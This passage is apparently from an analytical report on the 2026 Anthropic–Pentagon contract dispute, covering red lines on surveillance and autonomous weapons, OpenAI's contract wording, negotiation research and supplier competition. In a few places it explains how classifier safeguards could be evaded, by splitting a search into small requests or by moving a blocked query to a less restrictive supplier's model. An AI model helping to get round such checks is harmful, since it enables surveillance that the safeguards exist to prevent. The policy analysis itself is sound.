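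The talks then stalled, partly because Amodei fell ill. On 14 January Michael wrote that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV" (Dellinger, 2026, *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*). Amodei replied the next day with a detailed explanation of the guardrails he wanted. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he said he offered them "with tremendous respect and deference" for the Department's expertise. He wrote that the guardrails reflected how the models behaved and that he was not second-guessing military operations.

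Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". He told Amodei that the military did not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons. In another email, he asked Anthropic to trust the Department and its principle of all lawful use. By 15 February, Amodei thought some of Anthropic's intent had got lost "in the back and forth on legal language", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026).

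The Pentagon made what it called its "best and final" offer the day before the 27 February deadline. Michael told CBS News that the military had "made some very good concessions". It would acknowledge in writing the federal laws that restrict its surveillance of Americans and its long-standing policies on autonomous weapons. It had also invited Anthropic to take part in its AI ethics board. Amodei told Michael that the proposed wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

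On the last day, the Pentagon was reportedly ready to drop some qualifying phrases. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on foreign-intelligence material in return for a binding promise about commercial data on Americans, but the Pentagon refused. The two men kept exchanging drafts until at least 4 March, when Michael said he hoped his latest wording would work because "I am running out of time".

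The table shows how the main offers compare with the standard used in the experiments. The comparison rests on the assumption that Anthropic's protected value was its refusal to take part in the two uses, and the Pentagon's was its refusal to let a supplier limit lawful use.

| Offer | Did it cost the giver anything on its own protected value? | Did it change the practical terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon: acknowledge surveillance law in writing | No, the law already bound it | Very little |
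| Pentagon: acknowledge its own weapons policies in writing | Very little, unless the contract stopped it changing them | Very little |
| Pentagon: invite Anthropic to join its AI ethics board | Slightly, if the board's advice carried weight | No binding change |
| Anthropic: drop most of its restrictions | No, it kept both red lines | Yes, greatly |
| Anthropic: consider exceptions by phone (Michael's account) | Yes | Yes, but only with the company's permission |
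| Anthropic: acknowledge that the Department makes military decisions | Very little | No |
| Anthropic: let the NSA use Claude on foreign-intelligence material | Possibly | Yes |

### Why the Pentagon's offers fell short

The written acknowledgement of surveillance law was like the brother's promise to obey the will, because the Pentagon could have signed it without giving up any authority. The Pentagon already claimed to act only within the law. Signing it also would not have recognised Amodei's concern that the law is inadequate because it permits some domestic surveillance.

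The acknowledgement of weapons policy was slightly different, because the Pentagon writes that policy and can change it. Michael spoke only of acknowledging the policies. A contract that kept the existing rules in force for Claude even after the Pentagon changed them would have been a real concession on the military's principle, because the military would have accepted a limit beyond the law.

The ethics board came closest to a symbolic concession. Inviting a supplier to advise suggests that its moral views deserve a hearing, which Hegseth later denied with his language about "arrogance and betrayal." But a seat on an advisory board carries no veto, so the Pentagon would have kept its authority. The invitation also came with an ultimatum to accept the terms or face a designation, so a company might reasonably doubt that the board would listen to it.

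The offers may still have been made in good faith. Michael may have thought that Anthropic needed reassurance that the military would obey the law, and a written acknowledgement would provide some. It might also have helped in court if a later government had claimed that the contract let it ignore those laws.

### Why Anthropic's offers fell short

Anthropic gave up far more in practice, but cutting 25 pages of limits to two could not satisfy a customer that objected to any limit.

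Anthropic's offer to grant exceptions by phone, if Michael describes it correctly, is the most instructive failure. Anthropic compromised its own red line by allowing exceptions, yet the offer offended the Pentagon more than a flat ban might have done. A ban would let the military know in advance what it could not do with Claude, whereas the offer would require an officer to ask a company for permission in the middle of an attack. The concessions in the experiments also recognised something the other side held sacred, while this offer disregarded something the Pentagon held sacred.

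Amodei's public statement did contain the recognition the Pentagon wanted. He wrote that Anthropic understood that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He had also told officials that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the operation that a company executive had reportedly questioned. But Anthropic said it had never claimed authority over operations, so it gave up nothing by disclaiming it. The acknowledgement also came in the same statement as his refusal. Officials could easily have paid attention only to what followed it, as Iran's leaders did with Albright's apology.

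The offer to the National Security Agency was a practical exchange, though it may also have involved some compromise of Anthropic's principles, because foreign-intelligence collection can pick up Americans' communications. But the offer required a binding restriction on lawful use, which the Pentagon said it would not accept from a supplier.

### How each side explained the failure

Michael's explanation is that Anthropic wanted a kind of control no military could accept. He compared Claude to an aircraft, saying that Boeing does not tell the Pentagon where it may fly a plane. When Anthropic appealed to the "constitution" that sets out Claude's values, he asked, "What about our Constitution?" The blogger who transcribed the interview had planned operations in Kabul around restrictions allied governments placed on their troops, and recalls districts where only a small fraction of the soldiers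 could fight. On this view, even a sincere and reasonable limit makes a commander's plans less dependable.

That argument is serious, but much of Michael's evidence concerns restrictions that Anthropic had agreed to drop. His account of how the negotiations ended is also hard to reconcile with other records. He says Anthropic announced on the Thursday before the deadline that it was pulling out, but that same day Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026) reported that the company was not walking away. Michael was still thanking Amodei for a quick draft the following week.

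Anthropic says the Pentagon offered the appearance of safeguards but kept the power to ignore them. A person familiar with the company's position told CBS News that it had always viewed both restrictions as "substantive, non-negotiable commitments". In court, the company said giving them up would "contradict our deeply held values". Amodei told employees that the administration disliked Anthropic for not supporting President Trump and for favouring AI regulation. If he was right, no gesture about surveillance or weapons would have settled the dispute.

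Michael may also have had a personal motive, since financial disclosures show that he held stock in Anthropic's rival xAI (The Next Web, *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart*, 2026). But this conflict of interest does not explain the Pentagon's position very well, because Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

The emails of early March are hard to reconcile with any theory that a lack of recognition caused the dispute. The two sides came "very close" to agreement after a week of public insults and without any obvious symbolic concession. By then, the only remaining obstacle may have been the wording. Relations later worsened again, even though Anthropic gave government partners access to its Mythos model and committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. By October, Michael was ruling out Anthropic's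 return to the Pentagon, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

### What a better gesture might have been

The experiments and interviews suggest what each side could have offered. This is inference, not a record of anything they discussed.

The Pentagon could have said publicly that a loyal American company may refuse a lawful use on grounds of conscience, and that surveillance law was written before AI could combine everyone's records. Neither statement would have changed the contract's terms, but both would have weakened the Pentagon's claim that legality settles the matter, so making them would have meant conceding part of its own principle.

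A written ban on the two uses would have been a stronger offer, because it would have required the Pentagon to make a significant compromise on principle. The ban on autonomous weapons might have become more restrictive in practice as the technology improved. Michael's interest in commercial data suggests that the ban on surveillance would have restricted the Pentagon immediately, which would have made it a material concession.

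If Anthropic did propose exceptions by phone, it could have said that this was wrong because no company should have a place in the chain of command. It could also have conceded that a private company's refusal to serve an elected government does some harm to democracy, even when the refusal is justified. That would have been uncomfortable for a company whose chief executive had just published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, but it would not have required Anthropic to take part in either use.

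These gestures might still have failed, especially if the Pentagon mainly feared setting a precedent, since even a symbolic admission could encourage other suppliers to demand limits. They also would not have settled which data the Pentagon could analyse. At best, they might have made that question easier to negotiate, as with the leaders in the Middle East.

### When a symbol replaces a safeguard

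In the experiments, the practical terms were fixed, so nobody could lose a practical protection by accepting a gesture. In a real negotiation, one side may accept a gesture instead of a protection. If Anthropic had accepted the written acknowledgement and the place on the ethics board, it could have told its employees that the Pentagon had recognised their concerns, and Hegseth could have said that he had conceded no authority. But the Pentagon could then have used Claude to analyse Americans' movements and browsing histories wherever the law allowed it.

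The people described in those records were not party to the talks. An apology to a refugee goes to someone who suffered the loss, but an official's show of respect for Anthropic's values does nothing for a citizen whose movements the government is tracking. The concession could leave that citizen worse off if it makes the negotiators less angry and so removes the pressure for a binding rule.

A contractual ban has weaknesses too, since Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts and might never learn of a breach. But an official who saw Claude used for a banned purpose would have a clear violation to report, and Anthropic would have grounds to go to court or stop supplying new models. If the contract only acknowledged existing law, the official would have no violation to report as long as the surveillance was legal.

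## Rewording and reframing the prohibited use

A negotiator who will not trade a protected value may still accept a new description of the deal. In the last days of the talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon, much of the argument was about wording. As those talks collapsed, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said that its contract protected the same two red lines.

A new wording may let both sides keep their values, or it may hide the fact that one of them has given way. Suppose a chapel that allows no alcohol on its premises rents its hall to a rugby club that won't let a landlord tell its members what to drink. They could agree that no hirer may bring food or drink into the hall. This keeps alcohol out, and the club has accepted only a house rule that applies to everyone. Or they could agree that members will drink "responsibly", which would allow beer in the hall.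 Either wording might satisfy both sides when they sign, so the test is what it allows the club to do afterwards.

### How people react to a reworded trade-off

People are outraged by taboo trade-offs, but Tetlock's *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) reported that they often go along with one when somebody presents it as routine or tragic. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* gives an example of each. A speaker can make the exchange sound routine by talking vaguely about "costs and benefits" instead of naming the sacred value and the money. A speaker can make it sound tragic by presenting it as a choice between two sacred values. For example, people are more willing to sell their organs for transplants when told that this is the only way to save lives.

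The hospital experiment by Tetlock and colleagues suggests how much reframing could matter. Outrage at the director averaged 5.41 out of 7 when he let a five-year-old boy die and spent the money on the hospital's other needs, but 3.81 when he let the boy die and gave the only liver to another child. These were two different decisions, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of wording. But new equipment might also save children, and a director who said so would be presenting the first decision as a choice between children's lives, like the second.

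Tetlock also tested how firmly people opposed the sale of organs and adoption rights. According to *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, 90 per cent of those surveyed opposed such markets. They objected that the rich would get the organs and babies, that the poor would sell out of desperation, and that other solutions might exist. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a generous guaranteed income, and that every other method had failed. Sixty per cent were still opposed, so about a third of the opponents changed their minds when Tetlock addressed their stated objections. The rest evidently had some other objection. Tetlock had changed the proposal as well as its description, which makes it more striking that 60 per cent remained opposed.

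A later experiment found a larger shift in opinion. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2015), in *Sacred Values?*, surveyed 3,417 Americans online about regulated payments to organ donors or their families. Some first read a text of about 500 words on the organ shortage, the people who die waiting and ways to increase supply, including payment. Support was 52 per cent among those who had not read the text and 72 per cent among those who had. To encourage honesty, the researchers asked participants only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones.

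The text gave people new information, so this was not a test of rewording alone. It also described payment as a way to prevent deaths, as a speaker would to make the exchange seem tragic. The much higher starting level of support is harder to compare with Tetlock's result because the two studies used different proposals and participants.

A new description can also make a routine act seem forbidden. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked people to play insurance agents and set a price for fire cover in a high-risk neighbourhood. Some then learned that most of its residents were Black. The fire risk had not changed, but 27 of the 52 racially liberal participants revised their price, compared with 2 of the 48 racially conservative ones. Something similar may happen when an official speaks of analysing a commercial data set and a critic calls the same work mass surveillance, though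 each description draws attention to something true about the work.

Reframing works less well on a suspicious audience. *From the Commercial to the Communal* (McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock, 2012) studied churches and drug companies that used commercial methods. People found rebranding less acceptable for a church than for a credit union (3.47 compared with 5.53, with higher numbers meaning more acceptable). Organisations could reduce people's distress by appealing to the needs of the community, but this was less effective when people were alert to attempts to persuade them. Negotiators who have spent a week reading insults about each other are probably very alert to such attempts, so a soothing phrase is more likely to satisfy the public than the lawyers on the other side.

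Leaders also have a reason to avoid explaining a compromise in detail. In a study that Caplan describes, students judged politicians who defended a position on abortion in different ways. The more fully a politician acknowledged a difficult trade-off, the less his own side trusted him, and the other side liked him no better. Only deeply ambivalent people responded well. A chief executive who has to reassure employees may find it safer to say that a red line is intact than to explain which parts of it have moved.

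### Five ways to reframe a sacred value

Atran and Axelrod set out five methods that a negotiator could use without asking anyone to abandon a value.

- **Narrow the value.** A party can drop claims that are outdated or false, as when the researchers suggested that Hamas renounce the antisemitic forgery cited in its covenant. This can be slow. A mediator in Northern Ireland told them that comparable steps there took nine years.
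- **Use its ambiguity.** The United States had promised to accept only Japan's "unconditional surrender", while Japan insisted on keeping its emperor. American officials let the emperor keep his title and his liberty, and went on calling the surrender unconditional.
- **Change the context.** Cadets at West Point, the US military academy, learn a formal code of honesty and obedience and an informal one of loyalty to friends. Commanders sometimes let loyalty take precedence by not punishing a cadet who refuses to inform on a friend.
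- **Rank values for a time.** David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, accepted a partition that left out Jerusalem because he put statehood first.
- **Move responsibility.** When militants fired rockets from Gaza in early 2008, Israel blamed both Hamas, which controlled the territory, and its rival Fatah. It could have blamed Hamas alone, which would have protected its understandings with Fatah.

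Atran and Axelrod chose most of these cases with hindsight and could not compare them with similar disputes in which nobody tried reframing. Japan had also lost the war, which could also explain the outcome there. The list is more useful as a set of approaches to try than as evidence that they work.

Most of the methods have a parallel in the dispute over Claude. Anthropic narrowed its objection to surveillance by supporting lawful foreign intelligence work. Its ban on autonomous weapons ranked reliability above military advantage only until the technology improved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved responsibility for military operations away from the company. The Decoder reports him saying that OpenAI did not want a say in particular lawful military actions, but did want to use its expertise to design a safe system. A refusal then becomes an engineer's judgement about a product,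 which the Pentagon can accept more easily than a supplier's judgement about an operation.

Ambiguity is the riskiest method to use in a contract. In Japan's case, only the label was ambiguous. Both governments knew what would happen to the emperor, which was what mattered to the Japanese. Had the label been clear and his treatment ambiguous, they would only have postponed their quarrel until someone had to act.

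### "As appropriate", "intentionally" and "direct"

In its drafts for Anthropic, the Pentagon reportedly qualified its commitments with "as appropriate". An officer who promises to have a person check each target "as appropriate" has promised to do so whenever he thinks he should. The phrase lets the party whose conduct the promise is meant to limit decide when the promise applies, although the Pentagon may have included it innocently, since no drafter can foresee every emergency. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, similarly requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", so a contract that only repeated the directive would not specify how much judgment is enough.

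A ban on intentional surveillance depends on what the user is trying to do. Someone who points a camera at a diplomat's front door will also film the neighbours, but does not intend to watch them. Without a qualifier like "intentional", one stray American record in a foreign database would put the Pentagon in breach. But a search can examine millions of people who are not its targets, and an AI model makes such searches easy.

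OpenAI's red line rules out using its technology to "direct" autonomous weapons systems. Shoker, who used to work at OpenAI, argued that this wording would let the company's models form part of an autonomous weapon as long as they did not make the final decision. A model might, for example, rank a list of targets for a second program that chooses when to fire. Amodei instead described the weapon as a whole, as one that takes people "out of the loop entirely" and automates both choosing and attacking targets, so under his definition it does not matter which part of the job Claude does.

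In The Decoder's summary, Shoker's broader complaint is that AI companies keep their military policies vague so their leaders can stay flexible. Anthropic's unstated standard of reliability is open to the same complaint.

### OpenAI's contract and Anthropic's demands

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the main clauses of the agreement, published on 28 February, and additions dated 2 March. OpenAI listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. OpenAI said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The table compares the agreement's terms with what Anthropic sought.

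| Subject | What Anthropic sought | OpenAI's terms on 28 February | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes, subject to operational requirements and established safety protocols | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, "as consistent with" existing legal authorities | No intentional domestic surveillance |
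| Purchased data on Americans | A binding promise that unclassified commercial data would be off limits | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking or monitoring with such data |
| Defence intelligence agencies | Offered the NSA use of Claude on classified foreign-intelligence material | Handling of private information must comply with intelligence law | No use by agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement |
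| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with current models | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate ban | None that require a human's approval under the same rules | No change |
| Technical control | Two contractual bans that it could not enforce itself | Cloud only, with OpenAI running the safeguards | No change |

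Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that critics asked why the Pentagon would suddenly accept terms it had just refused Anthropic. For the February text, a difference in the terms explains much of this. A ban on "unconstrained" monitoring allows monitoring under some constraint, and the phrase "as consistent with these authorities" ties even that ban to existing law. OpenAI made the stronger claim that the contract explicitly said mass domestic surveillance was not a lawful use, but the clauses it published in February do not contain those words.

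The weapons clause also depends on existing rules, so if the Pentagon stopped requiring human control over some type of weapon, the clause would no longer cover that type. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) examined that question in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* and highlighted the contract's opening permission, "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law".

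The published wording only partly supports OpenAI's answer. It includes the date of Directive 3000.09, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The sentence about human control refers to law, regulation and policy without any date. The years in the surveillance statutes' names don't show which version applies, because Congress can amend a 1978 Act without renaming it. Another clause may fix the date. If none does, OpenAI and the Pentagon could each defend a different reading.

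#### What changed in March

The March addition is much stronger. It bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Three days earlier, the Pentagon had refused to promise Anthropic that commercial data on Americans would be off limits.

The March text probably limits the Pentagon more than the law does. A government lawyer might argue that the new ban covers only surveillance that is already illegal, because it begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws". But the ban also mentions purchased data. If buying and analysing that data is legal, as Amodei said, a ban on illegal surveillance would not affect it, and there would have been little reason to mention it. Courts usually prefer a reading that gives every part of a contract some effect.

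The Pentagon had said it would never accept such a limit from a supplier. Its lawyers may have been able to sign this one because it is worded as a clarification. The sentence on purchased data begins "For the avoidance of doubt" and records what the Department "understands" the limit to mean. An official can say it clarifies what the military was already bound to do, and OpenAI can call it a ban. If the Pentagon obeys it, both sides have kept their protected values, as the chapel and the rugby club did with the house rule.

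Anthropic's request was still broader because it would have barred the use of a type of data, whereas OpenAI's clause forbids certain purposes. A rule about data is easier to check, because an auditor only has to find out what went into the system. A rule about purposes leaves the Pentagon more room for legitimate work, but the auditor has to determine what the analyst was trying to do.

### Whether keeping the model in the cloud rules out autonomous weapons

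OpenAI relied on more than the contract's wording. Its models would run only in data centres, not on "edge" devices such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, so a contract limited to data centres could not allow one. The company would also run its own safeguards, including classifiers (programs that look for forbidden uses). Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would be "in the loop".

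Anthropic rejected a cloud-only arrangement because a drone can take instructions from a distant data centre. The Decoder notes that the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability programme is also moving computing power closer to the fighting. In Anthropic's view, a model that makes battlefield decisions raises the same ethical problem whether its server is in Virginia or in a war zone.

Anthropic has the stronger argument here. An enemy can jam the signal, which is a good reason not to depend on a remote model in combat, but such a weapon is still possible. A remote model could choose the targets before a drone takes off, or guide it for as long as the link lasts. OpenAI said it was "confident" that its models could not power autonomous weapons, but it based this on its safeguards, the contract and existing law as well as on running the models in the cloud.

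Cloud deployment also lets the supplier see more than Anthropic could. OpenAI said its arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, and update its classifiers as it learned more. Other laboratories, it said, had weakened their models' guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built limits into its models, but the controls on Claude Gov were weak. OpenAI's claim to have the stronger agreement is therefore plausible on enforcement.

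OpenAI also kept "full discretion" over its safeguards. If one of its classifiers blocks a lawful request, it stops the officer who made it as surely as a contractual ban would. The Pentagon thus seems to have accepted a kind of limit built into the software that it would not accept in a contract. It may have done so because of how Altman described the restriction.

Under the arrangement, OpenAI may design the safeguards, and the Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes. If a classifier blocks a use that government lawyers have approved, each side can cite a term in its favour. The published clauses do not specify which term prevails, or whether the cleared staff could stop an operation or only advise on it.

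### Purchased location data under each wording

Suppose a defence office buys six months of phone location records for an American city. The records carry no names, but a phone that is at the same address every night is easy to connect to a person. One analyst asks an AI model to find every phone that was at a protest outside an army base and work out where each owner lives. Another is looking for a foreign spy's contacts and asks for every phone that was repeatedly at a consulate. Most of those phones belong to Americans who were there for visas.

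The table gives the most natural reading of each wording, assuming Amodei is right that the government may lawfully buy such records.

| Wording | Search for protesters | Search for a spy's contacts | Who judges first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lawful purposes | Permitted unless another law forbids it | Permitted | Government lawyers |
| No monitoring of Americans except "as appropriate" | Permitted if the office thinks it appropriate | Permitted if the office thinks it appropriate | The office doing the search |
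| OpenAI's terms on 28 February | Disputed | Probably permitted | Government lawyers |
| OpenAI's terms with the March addition | Forbidden | Disputed | The Pentagon, while OpenAI can monitor use |
| Commercial data on Americans off limits, as Anthropic asked | Forbidden | Forbidden | The Pentagon, while Anthropic cannot monitor use |

Whether OpenAI's February terms allow the search for protesters depends on how several words are defined. The contract requires a defined foreign intelligence purpose when the Pentagon handles private information for "intelligence activities", and a protest by local people would not provide one. But the office might say that it was protecting a base, not gathering intelligence. It might also argue that records anyone can buy are not "private information", or that the monitoring is constrained because a written policy limits who may see the results. OpenAI could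 reject all three arguments, but it would then be disputing definitions with the government's lawyers.

The March addition removes most of that leeway. Finding out where particular protesters live is deliberate tracking, and the office can no longer justify it by the source of the data. The other search is harder to classify. The analyst is deliberately examining Americans' movements, but only to find people in contact with a foreign agent. A Pentagon lawyer could say that the agent is the target and everyone else's records are incidental. A critic could answer that the analyst asked for a list of people, most of whom are Americans. The NSA would need a new agreement with OpenAI before running the search, and that agreement could be worded differently.

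Anthropic's wording gives a clear answer in both cases, but its flat ban on the data would stop the hunt for a spy's contacts along with the other search. Anthropic supports lawful counterintelligence and might approve of that hunt. This is a fair argument for the Pentagon's position, and it may be why Michael resisted the ban. The two sides could have addressed it with a narrow exception, such as permission to search for a named foreign agent's contacts with a judge's approval.

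In every row of the table, the Pentagon makes the first decision. OpenAI's ability to monitor use matters most at the next step, because a supplier cannot object to a search it never learns about. But a classifier may miss a search that an analyst has split into small requests. If the analyst asks where one numbered device spends the night, nothing in the request shows that the device belongs to a protester or that the office bought the data. OpenAI said it could end the contract if it found a breach, but it would then be leaving a customer that had just declared another American supplier a national security risk for refusing its terms.

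Before signing, negotiators can test whether the wording has settled any of the disagreement by asking both sides about a few such cases. If the Pentagon and the developer give different answers about the protesters and the consulate, they still disagree about the use itself. The official who spoke to Axios said that the military could not negotiate every use one by one, which is reasonable, but attaching half a dozen agreed examples to a contract would take far less work.

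## When the government can turn to another developer

A developer's refusal prevents a use only if nobody else will supply a good enough substitute. If another developer will, the refusal delays the use until the government has switched suppliers. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February 2026, other developers were willing to sell, but only Claude was running on the Pentagon's classified networks, and changing suppliers took about seven months.

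The work that moved away from Anthropic was work Claude had already been doing. The Pentagon said it did not want either of the two uses Anthropic had ruled out, and there is no clear public evidence that it has since used another company's model for either.

### The contracts with rival developers

Before the ultimatum, the Pentagon was pressing four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI) to accept use for "all lawful purposes" in both classified and unclassified work. An official told Axios that one of Anthropic's three rivals had agreed and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. Officials had a motive to say this during a negotiation, but the rivals soon signed.

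- 23 February: xAI agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, in classified systems for all lawful uses. That made it the second company after Anthropic with approval for classified work, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).
- 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic: Sam Altman of OpenAI and Emil Michael spoke by phone. They had a rough framework within a day, according to *New York Times* reporting summarised by The Decoder.
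- 26 February: Altman told his staff in a memo that OpenAI would push for the same two limits as Anthropic, as Nolan reported.
- 27 February: Altman said publicly that he shared Anthropic's red lines, a statement covered in OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). Trump ordered agencies off Claude at 3:47 p.m., and Hegseth announced the designation at 5:14 p.m. At 10 p.m. Altman and Michael were settling the last details of OpenAI's contract, which Altman then announced.
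- 1 May: The Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks and added an eighth, Oracle, a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

Accounts differ on who made the first call. The *New York Times* reported that Altman phoned Michael, but Michael told the *New Yorker*, in an interview relayed by Hvylya, that he "needed to hurry and find alternatives" and "called Sam". Either way, the Pentagon had a much better outside option by the deadline than at the start of the week. Anthropic may not have known this. Altman's public support for Anthropic's red lines could easily have suggested that the Pentagon would face the same demands from OpenAI.

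*OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) describes a staff meeting on the afternoon of the deadline. Altman said the government was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract and would not force the company to make a model do something it had refused to do. An OpenAI official at the meeting blamed Anthropic's failure partly on Amodei, whose blog posts had upset Pentagon leaders. If that is right, the Pentagon wanted a more agreeable supplier as well as the all-lawful-purposes clause, which OpenAI accepted.

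The May agreements are harder to judge. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists the first seven companies as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. SpaceX by then included xAI. Some of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so not all of them could replace Claude. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information" about safeguards in these contracts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the later suppliers obtained limits like OpenAI's.

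### What made Claude hard to replace

Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

One difficulty was the quality of the alternatives. People who spoke to Axios doubted that Grok could match Claude, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. A contractor told Reuters, in a report of 19 March carried by WDEZ, that Claude was "the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael was telling reporters that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster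 than both, as Vincent reported. Neither source was neutral, since the contractor was losing a favourite tool and Michael was defending his own decision. But both could have been right when they spoke, because developers release new models every few months. A developer whose refusal is effective because it has the best model may not keep that advantage for long.

Security clearance can delay a switch to another developer. OpenAI had no accreditation for classified systems when its talks began, according to Hvylya. xAI had approval, but in March Anthropic was still the only company whose models the Pentagon had deployed on those systems, according to CBS News. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

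Claude was also built into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and target weapons. The system contained prompts and workflows that developers had written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir had to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the system. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, staff who had used Claude to query large data sets went back to doing some of the work by hand in Excel, and developers stood to lose the AI agents they had built.

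One official's experience suggests that these connections can matter more than the model. The official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, because the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email. Those limits would also have applied to a better model on the same platform.

Some people also delayed the change. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" it, and the chief information officer of a federal agency planned to do the same, hoping the two sides would settle. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to a rival or remove Claude in a way that would make it easy to restore.

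In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned to stop by the end of August but ran late because Claude was in so many systems, according to 정's Korean summary of the BBC report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

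The Pentagon missed its own deadline but easily beat Saunders's estimate. The official who told Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be hard was right, and so was Hegseth when he told Anthropic that he had other vendors. If the Pentagon had wanted a forbidden use that only Claude could perform, Anthropic's refusal would have delayed it by months. Such a delay has little value unless Congress or the courts use the time.

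### Why the Pentagon wants several suppliers

Michael now regards the Pentagon's reliance on Claude as a mistake, for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's principles. He told reporters in September that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and would have been in trouble if that model had fallen behind its competitors. He wanted several developers because the leading one can change from month to month.

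Hegseth objected to the military depending on a company's consent. When he announced the designation, he wrote that troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech" (quoted in Bloomberg, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). Since Anthropic could not switch off a model already in use, the main risks were that Claude would decline a task or that the company would withhold a newer version. With three suppliers, the military can carry on if it loses any one of them.

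Both arguments are sound reasons for the Pentagon to add suppliers, but they don't show that it needed to exclude Anthropic. It could have kept using Anthropic's model for everything the two restrictions allowed and bought other models for the rest. According to The Decoder, the CIA and other intelligence agencies wanted something similar and privately pushed for a settlement.

Having several suppliers also weakens the limits each one sets. Suppose one of OpenAI's classifiers blocks an analyst's search of Americans' location records. If the analyst is free to try the same search on Grok, the effective limit is the least restrictive supplier's. The Pentagon has a good reason to want analysts to have this freedom, since a classifier can also block a proper search by mistake.

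### Why rival developers struggle to hold a shared line

If every capable developer refused a use, the Pentagon would have nobody to turn to. But each developer gains by accepting when the others refuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers can supply the government. If both refuse full use, the government buys restricted use from each, and each gains 30. If only one refuses, the government drops it and the other gains 45. If both accept, they compete on price and gain 25 each. The table shows what one developer gains, first if it cares only about money and then if it also counts full use as a moral loss of 20.

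| Developer's choice | Rival refuses | Rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse full use | 30 | 0 |
| Accept, caring only about money | 45 | 25 |
| Accept, with a moral cost of 20 | 25 | 5 |

A developer that cares only about money should accept, whether its rival accepts or refuses. If both accept, each gains 25, but each would have gained 30 if both had refused. This is a collective-action problem because each developer's best individual choice leaves both worse off.

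A developer with a moral cost would rather refuse if its rival refuses, but would rather accept than lose the contract to a rival that accepts. It should refuse only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to refuse. A developer with a protected value refuses in every case, but it cannot stop the state from buying elsewhere.

The Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees who signed the open letter supporting Anthropic wrote that officials were trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", and that this worked only if "none of us know where the others stand". That is true of developers with a moral cost like the one in the table, because each will refuse once it is confident that the other will. But if developers care only about money, learning that a rival will refuse gives them a reason to accept, because the whole contract is then available.

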